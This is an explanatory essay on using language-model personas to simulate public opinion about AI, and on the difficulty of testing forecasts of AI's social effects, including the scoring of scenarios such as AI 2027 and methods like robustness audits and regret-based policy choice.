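Forecasters often need to know how much opinion will change, for example how many more people would support a ban after an AI-assisted crime. Researchers can measure this in an experiment by showing a news story to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves. To simulate the experiment, they give the story to some personas but not others, and subtract one group's average support from the other's. If both groups are ten points too favourable to a ban, the error cancels out, so a simulated population can predict the effect of an event even when it gets the level of support wrong.

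One large test of this kind used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the real ones. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. It also did well on studies that nobody had published or posted by its training cutoff, so memorised results can't explain its success.

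However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation does not measure this kind of error. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect. In a simulation that used such predictions directly, the public would overreact to every incident. To correct for this, the builder can shrink the predictions by a factor estimated from past experiments. A second collection contained 15 very large studies that tested 606 effects. The correlations there were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

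Predictions are less reliable when the effect depends on who the person is. *The AI interviewer* describes a project that used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. It recovered 76% of the main effects (the average effect of one factor) but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. An example of an interaction would be an AI incident alarming parents more than other people. In another project, GPT-4 predicted the results of field experiments, which are run in everyday settings, with about 78% accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that GPT-4 was less accurate on studies about gender and studies outside the West.

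Simulated people may not be necessary for such predictions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested GPT-4's forecasts of a large study on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. One study does not establish that direct forecasts are better than personas, but researchers who simulate an experiment should also report a direct forecast.

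Training a language model on human data helps it predict how real people respond. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, its answers matched the distribution of human responses 36% better than before fine-tuning. Another version of the paper reports a 26% improvement.

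#### Combining personas with a small survey

Researchers can also use simulated answers to improve a human study instead of replacing it. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, analyse several ways to do this. A basic version is

estimate = average of the predictions + average of (human answer − prediction).

Researchers use the model to predict answers for a large group, then survey a small sample of people to measure the model's average error. If the model predicts 60% support for a ban, but its predictions for the sample are four points too high on average, the corrected estimate is 56%. Even a biased model can help, because the human sample is used to correct the bias.

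How much the simulated predictions help depends on how closely they correlate with individual people's answers. If the correlation is r, a well-tuned combination of the two can remove at most a fraction r² of the sampling variance. At best, a survey of 500 people becomes as precise as one of about 520 with the twins' correlation of 0.2, or about 980 with a correlation of 0.7. Zhu and colleagues tried this approach on their foreign-policy experiments and found that simulated answers sometimes improved estimates from an unrepresentative human sample.

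### When people influence each other

Personas can each look realistic and still produce the wrong group outcome. Suppose 100 employees are thinking of joining a protest against AI monitoring at work, and each will join once a certain number of colleagues have done so. One person needs no colleagues to join first, the next needs one, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 join. Now suppose a simulation gets the average right, at 49.5 colleagues, but every persona needs between 30 and 69. Then nobody starts the protest, and it never happens.

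The example follows the threshold models that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. Language models are prone to this kind of failure because their personas vary too little. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call the result an "average persona". In one number-choosing game, GPT-4 and people both favoured 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 picked other numbers much less often. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of simulated populations. Most compared their results with human data, but fewer than half checked whether the agents varied as much as people, and most of those that checked found that the agents varied less.

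Some outcomes can occur even when people differ little from one another. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, neighbourhoods separate even if everyone has the same mild preference for similar neighbours. People who build simulations should therefore check whether the outcome depends on a few unusual people or firms, such as the first employees to protest or the first firms to adopt a product.

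Making groups more distinct does not necessarily fix the problem. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. Suppose 60% of one party and 40% of another party of equal size support a law, but a simulation puts support at 95% and 5%. Overall support is still 50%, but the simulation has almost eliminated the dissenters within each party, who might have broken a deadlock.

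The strong results for survey experiments concern people who respond once and alone. Simulating people who interact can introduce further errors. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of the discussion site Reddit in which early likes and dislikes swayed the agents more than they sway people. In a forecast of how an AI product spreads, agents that copy each other too readily would produce sudden surges and collapses in adoption. Several studies have compared simulated discussions with past records from Reddit or Twitter, but Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even studies with objective data rarely establish operational validity.

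### Robustness audits

Before comparing a simulation with reality, researchers can check how much small design choices change its results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*.

Their first experiment was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both players had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran 30 games with each version.

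When GPT-5.2 played both sides, agents with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format doesn't matter. Describing the game in moral terms also made the agents more cooperative, but changing how they saw the history of earlier rounds had little effect. In a simulation of competing AI companies, reformatting the prompts could make companies race when they would otherwise have cooperated on safety.

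The second experiment simulated an online argument about whether to regulate advanced AI. One hundred agents posted, replied and shared for 15 rounds, seeing only posts from their neighbours in a network. When the two sides were most mixed in the starting network, 46% of interactions were between agents on the same side. Slightly more clustering at the start raised that share to 54%. Showing agents ten posts at a time instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%, but changing how often they were active or how much they remembered made no significant difference. The experiment did not test how opinions shift, because each agent's opinion was fixed.

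Ye and colleagues interpret these two kinds of sensitivity differently. Clustering is a measurable property of a society, so a result that depends on it may hold in some societies and not in others. A result that depends on the layout of a persona comes from the software, because that layout does not correspond to anything in a society.

They ask researchers to consider eight design choices. The examples apply them to a simulated public that hears about an AI incident.

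| What to vary | Example |
|---|---|
| Language model | Use models from several companies |
| Description of agents | Build personas from survey answers instead of biographies |
| Beliefs and reasoning | Let agents reason before they answer, or not |
| Memory | Keep the last week of news or the last year |
| Interaction | Change who can see whose posts |
| Intervention | Have the government respond after a day or a month |
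| Environment | Make the social network more or less clustered |
| Population | Use 100 agents or 1,000, and different mixes of people |

Five more variations change only how the simulation is presented to the language model: the format, the order of instructions, the wording, the way past events are shown, and the order in which agents act.

Testing three versions of all 13 choices in every combination would take about 1.6 million set-ups. Changing one choice at a time takes 27 set-ups, or 810 runs if each is run 30 times. At Larooij and Törnberg's example prices, those runs would cost about $4,000 to $81,000, and they would miss problems that appear only when two choices change together. Ye and colleagues don't expect anyone to test everything, and would require little from a simulation that only generates ideas, more from one that claims to explain why something happens, and most from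 one that evaluates a public policy. Before the tests, researchers should state their claim and which results would count as upholding it. Afterward, they should report which choices they left untested.

A simulation can pass an audit and still be inaccurate. DeepSeek's players, for example, might be equally unlike real people in every format. Researchers also have no agreed test of accuracy to apply after an audit. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* calls for shared benchmarks and open data because research groups evaluate their simulations in inconsistent ways. Some builders have begun to respond. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of how AI systems are evaluated, uses standard validation methods and also checks that its language-model actors behave coherently.

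### Explanation or prediction

Wu and colleagues argue that simulated populations should help explain social patterns, and that prediction should not be their main goal. Schelling's model showed how mild preferences for similar neighbors can segregate a city, even though it did not reproduce any particular one. Copying a real society in detail requires more assumptions, which make it easier for a model to match past data by accident. Many claimed predictions also concern past events, so they may have succeeded because the language model's training data included the outcomes.

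The *Nature* study is the best evidence on the other side, since it includes results that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Jacy Anthis, who works on such simulations, told Stanford University (2025) that another year of work could improve them substantially. But success at predicting experiments does not justify every claim. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes the criticism that followed when other researchers claimed to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025) suggests that language models may never be good substitutes for human participants when the aim is to learn something new about people.

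Explaining outcomes with language model simulations may be no easier than predicting them. Schelling's model explains segregation because a reader can follow every rule, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can follow in the same way. Larooij and Törnberg warn that these simulations may be too complicated to explain anything and too inaccurate to serve as data. They see more promise in using the simulations to explore ideas at an early stage.

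Much of the disagreement arises because the successful predictions are of average reactions to a single message, while Wu and colleagues focus on what happens when varied people interact. The evidence supports using personas to choose which messages or measures to test on real people, to estimate the direction and relative size of average reactions, and to make the results of a human survey somewhat more precise. It does not support using them to replace polls on new issues, predict what individuals will do, or forecast how a movement or market will develop.

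For the release question, a builder could therefore take the starting level of public concern from a real poll. The personas would estimate how much each kind of incident raises concern, and the builder would shrink those estimates. Past polls would be used to determine how quickly concern fades. Asking 1,000 personas about 20 kinds of incident, and once about no incident, takes 21,000 calls to a language model. Asking them every month in 1,000 year-long rollouts would take 12 million calls.

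## Why the effects of AI resist testing

Researchers can test within weeks how well a simulated public predicts people's reaction to a news story. But the effects of AI on jobs, laws and the balance of power take years to unfold and happen only once. Even a simulation with realistic actors would therefore be hard to test, for five reasons.

### Few outcomes and long horizons

If a simulation answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and guessing would be right half the time, it takes about 47 independent questions to show that the simulation does better than guessing. If its true success rate is 60%, it takes about 194. Both figures assume the usual standards of a 5% chance of crediting a simulation that only guesses and an 80% chance of recognising one with the stated success rate. With one question per decade about a single country, 47 questions would take 470 years.

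Adding countries shortens the wait less than one might expect, because their outcomes are related. If the outcomes in any two countries have a correlation of ρ, then n countries provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty countries are worth fewer than five independent ones, and even a thousand are worth no more than five. Most countries use AI models from the same few companies, so the real correlation may well be higher.

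The builder can test the monthly steps instead of the final outcome, since 50 governments provide 600 monthly decisions a year. But distinguishing a 3% monthly chance of a restriction from a 2% one takes about 1,750 decisions, or almost three years of data, even if all 50 governments act independently. Monthly tests are also poor at detecting slow changes, such as firms reorganising around AI, because these have little effect in any single month.

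### Behaviour that changes with the rules

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new public policy, because people behave differently once the rules change. Suppose AI companies voluntarily report about 50 incidents a year, and a new law suspends any model with more than five reported incidents. A simulation fitted to the old reports would predict many suspensions. But the law would give companies a reason to report less, so there might be few suspensions, and the regulator would know less than before.

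Economists usually respond to this problem by modelling what people want and letting them adapt to the new rule. Language models make this easy to attempt because a builder can describe the law in a prompt and ask what a company would do. To check whether real companies would do the same, the builder can fit the simulation to the years before an earlier legal change, such as a law on reporting data breaches, and have it predict the years after. This tests how the simulated companies adapt to one kind of law, but the next law may create different incentives.

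### Discoveries nobody can describe yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the whole course of history, because history depends on future knowledge. Anyone who could describe a discovery in detail beforehand would already have made it. The argument applies especially to AI, which results from research and also speeds it up.

But a forecaster may be able to predict how fast discoveries will come, or what they will make possible, without knowing what they are. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a scenario called "What 2026 looks like". He correctly predicted that AI agents that browse the web and work alone for long periods would appear in 2025. But he expected companies to build them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world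 in 2026*, that companies had used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

Forecasts of the rate of discovery have often been far off. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. Bio Anchors, a model that forecast human-level AI by estimating how much computing power it would need, gave a median date of 2053. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2023 version that accounted for AI speeding up its own development moved the date to 2043, which now looks late too.

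Todd traces some of these errors to two mistakes that someone building a simulation could avoid. Todd's early forecasts assumed a rate of AI progress halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Todd also thought of progress in percentage points, although on many tests a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

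A published forecast can change what people do. Suppose the chance of a serious AI incident is 40% if nobody expects one, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the chance by half a point. A forecast of 40% would reduce the chance to 20%. A forecast of about 27% would be correct, because the precautions it led to would reduce the chance to about 27%. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and other economists showed that a forecast like this exists whenever the reaction changes gradually with the forecast. Finding it requires knowing how people will react, which is rarely possible.

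Analysts can also keep a forecast sealed until the outcome is known, which makes the test fair but means the forecast can't serve as a warning. A conditional forecast is a compromise, because analysts can publish it in advance but can score it only if its condition holds. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo founded, forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. The forecast, published in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also urge companies to pause. If companies do pause, the condition will fail and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

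Published forecasts can affect simulations too. If a language model was trained on a famous scenario about AI, the companies it simulates may follow that scenario, which will then seem to have independent support.

### Roads not taken

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings, one with a race between the United States and China and one with a slowdown. The slowdown ending is meant to show how events might go better from roughly the same starting point. At most one ending can happen, so at least one can't be tested against events. Advice has the same problem, because a government that follows it will never see what would have happened otherwise.

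Comparing countries that did and did not pass a law only partly solves the problem, because countries tend to pass laws when they are already worried. If serious incidents occur in 30% of the countries with a reporting law and 20% of those without, the law may still have reduced incidents where it passed. Random assignment avoids this problem for small measures. For example, a regulator could choose by lottery which companies to inspect, and a simulation could forecast beforehand how the inspected companies will differ from the rest. No government will ban AI models by lottery, however. Researchers can replay a game with and without a change, but real cabinets may react differently from the players.

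### How two scenarios have fared

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario by starting from the present, making a best guess about the next year, and continuing from that guess. It was in effect a single rollout done by hand. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores the 35 predictions it made about 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
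| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Over half of the predictions in Kokotajlo's scenario were right, though he never expected every detail to be. The share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, which would fit with errors accumulating, but with so few predictions it could also be chance. One person scored them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. There is no baseline for comparison, and the predictions can't be given a Brier score because they had no probabilities attached. The scenario also attracted reviewers because it already looked accurate, and if many people write scenarios, the best one will look impressive even if luck played a large part.

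The reviewer had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones, which are the kind a simulation of AI's effects has to make. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate systems for different political groups. He told Collier that he had extended a trend of technology companies openly favouring the left in their moderation, but some of them later supported Donald Trump. He is still unsure how much AI propaganda there is, because the people who run it don't publish figures. Some social predictions are therefore hard to score even after their date has passed.

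For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues again wrote one period at a time. They extrapolated trends in computing power and test scores, ran about 25 tabletop exercises, and took comments from over 100 people. They considered the forecast much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards, when AI begins to accelerate its own development. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that working out a specific sequence of events is valuable even if that sequence is unlikely.

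*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. The table gives three of its results and one from Todd.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
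| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. An article in Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centre construction. AI's speedup of software research, which matters more to the scenario, was only 17% of the predicted level. The scenario's defenders replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the prediction. Both points are fair. Averaging the predictions can hide a failure on the research speedup, which drives the other variables.

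### The revisions of November 2026

Within months, that variable seemed to be ahead of the scenario. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months before that calculation, the chance of this was below 4% in even the fastest version of their forecasting model.

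They then used several methods to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI helps employees, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
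| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Run the forecasting model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method resembles the approximate Bayesian computation that modellers use for fitting. If a model gives an event a chance of less than 4%, fewer than 40 of 1,000 runs pass the filter, and those runs may match for the wrong reasons. When the runs also had to match an estimate for May 2026, the predicted arrival was later. The methods roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use data about Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

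Previous forecasts by the *AI 2027* team had moved both earlier and later. When *AI 2027* came out, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for the kind of AI it describes, but thought there was more than an even chance that the AI would arrive later. The median forecast was therefore never 2027. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from a newer one, and so exaggerated the delay.

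By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for when coding would be automated was late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. Those forecasts relied on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a software task AI can complete with a given reliability, based on the time the task takes people. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation, and added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

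### A disagreement about what sets the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the day of the November forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by AI agents.

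Anyone who builds a simulation of AI's effects has to assume, knowingly or not, how much other processes will speed up along with AI. Suppose finding a new drug takes five years and testing it takes seven. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5. If it also halves the testing time, the total falls to four years. Lawmaking raises the same issue. If a law takes 18 months to pass, three major models come out in that time at a rate of one every six months, and nine at a rate of one every two months. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the builder assumes that parliaments will speed up too.

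The record so far does not settle which view is right. Todd finds no large effects on employment or economic output, which is what most forecasters expected. Kokotajlo overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories but underestimated how quickly people would take up AI. He expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and now puts the number in the billions. The builder should therefore make the speed of each stage a separate setting and run the simulation under both views.

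### Early indicators

If a forecast concerns 2050 or 2100, analysts can look for earlier events that would change it. At the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a method for choosing such events (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). They asked 21 experts and three skilled forecasters which plausible events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight people, nearly all superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view.

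One question is whether AI systems in some country will seriously restrict people's lives by 2030. The answer counts as yes if, for example, the systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months.

A simplified calculation shows how to measure the value of such a question. The experts' average estimate of the extinction risk was 17%. Suppose the restrictions have a 10% chance of happening, and would raise the estimate to 35%. If they don't happen, the estimate must fall to 15%, because 0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 15% = 17%. The expected squared change is

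0.1 × (0.35 − 0.17)² + 0.9 × (0.15 − 0.17)² = 0.0036.

This is how much the answer would improve the expected Brier score of the long-range forecast. The maximum improvement, from knowing for certain whether extinction will happen, is 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141, and the question is worth about 2.6% of that. Asking about an event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening but would raise the estimate to 90% is worth about 0.4% of the maximum.

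On the study's scale, the superforecasters valued the question about restrictions at 3.55% of the maximum, while the best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. But platforms don't choose their questions for this purpose, and eight people made the estimates quickly. Nobody will know until the events occur whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expect to.

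A simulation could make this search easier. An analyst would run long rollouts, group them by whether an early event occurred, and compare how they end. The events that best predict whether a rollout ends well or badly are candidates for monitoring, although the comparison shows only what matters within the simulation.

An indicator should also distinguish between rival theories. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about how soon AI will match humans, because one thinks the tests measure little of what matters. A better indicator for this dispute is whether expert reviewers begin to accept AI agents' research papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep testing this.

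### Registered forecasts and logical checks

Forecasters can register their predictions in advance, as members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel do. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. In both cases forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but the two errors are not independent, because rapid progress raises both test scores and revenue.

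Forecasters should register the scoring rule too, because the result can depend on it. The 65% figure for *AI 2027* is an average over categories of prediction, while the average over individual predictions is 75% and their median is 84%. One series on the length of coding tasks was at 104% of the expected pace when compared with a typical run of the original model, but at 66% when compared with the curve in a published graph that contained an error.

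Logical checks don't require outcomes, so they work even for forecasts about 2100. For example, the chance of a restriction by December can't be lower than the chance by June, and the overall chance must equal the average of the chances with and without an incident, weighted by how likely the incident is. Counts from one set of rollouts always pass these checks, so the builder should compare separate sets. One way is to save the states the simulation reaches after one month, start new rollouts from each, and average the results. If the average differs from the original forecast by more than sampling error, the saved state probably leaves out something that the rest of the simulation uses.

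The same logic applies when people revise their forecasts. If a forecaster can predict that next quarter's forecast will be earlier, this quarter's should already be earlier. The AI Futures Project's three updates from April to November 2026 all moved towards earlier dates, but if each update were equally likely to move either way, all three would move in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. Consistency is also only a minimum requirement, because forecasts can obey every rule of probability and still be wrong.

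### Choosing between rival simulations

If a government has to act before anyone knows which simulation is right, it can look for a policy that does reasonably well in all of them. Suppose two simulations each score three policies from 0 to 100, taking their costs into account. AI capabilities set the pace of change in one simulation, and institutions set it in the other. A policy's regret is how far its score falls below that of the best policy in the same simulation.

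| Option | Score if capabilities set the pace | Score if institutions set the pace | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Require tests before every release | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Require incident reports and prepare emergency powers | 60 | 70 | 10 |

The last option is not the best in either simulation, but it is close to the best in both. The government can choose it without estimating how likely each simulation is to be right.

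The result depends on which simulations are in the table. If they all use the same language model, they may share a bias, and an option that looks safe in each could fail in reality. Adding a far-fetched simulation can also change the choice, since this method gives an unlikely disaster as much weight as a likely one. The builders should therefore begin with the factors that experts disagree about. CFG, a European think tank, started from 25 such factors when it wrote its scenarios for AI. With just two values for each, 25 factors allow over 33 million combinations, so someone still has to choose which few to simulate.
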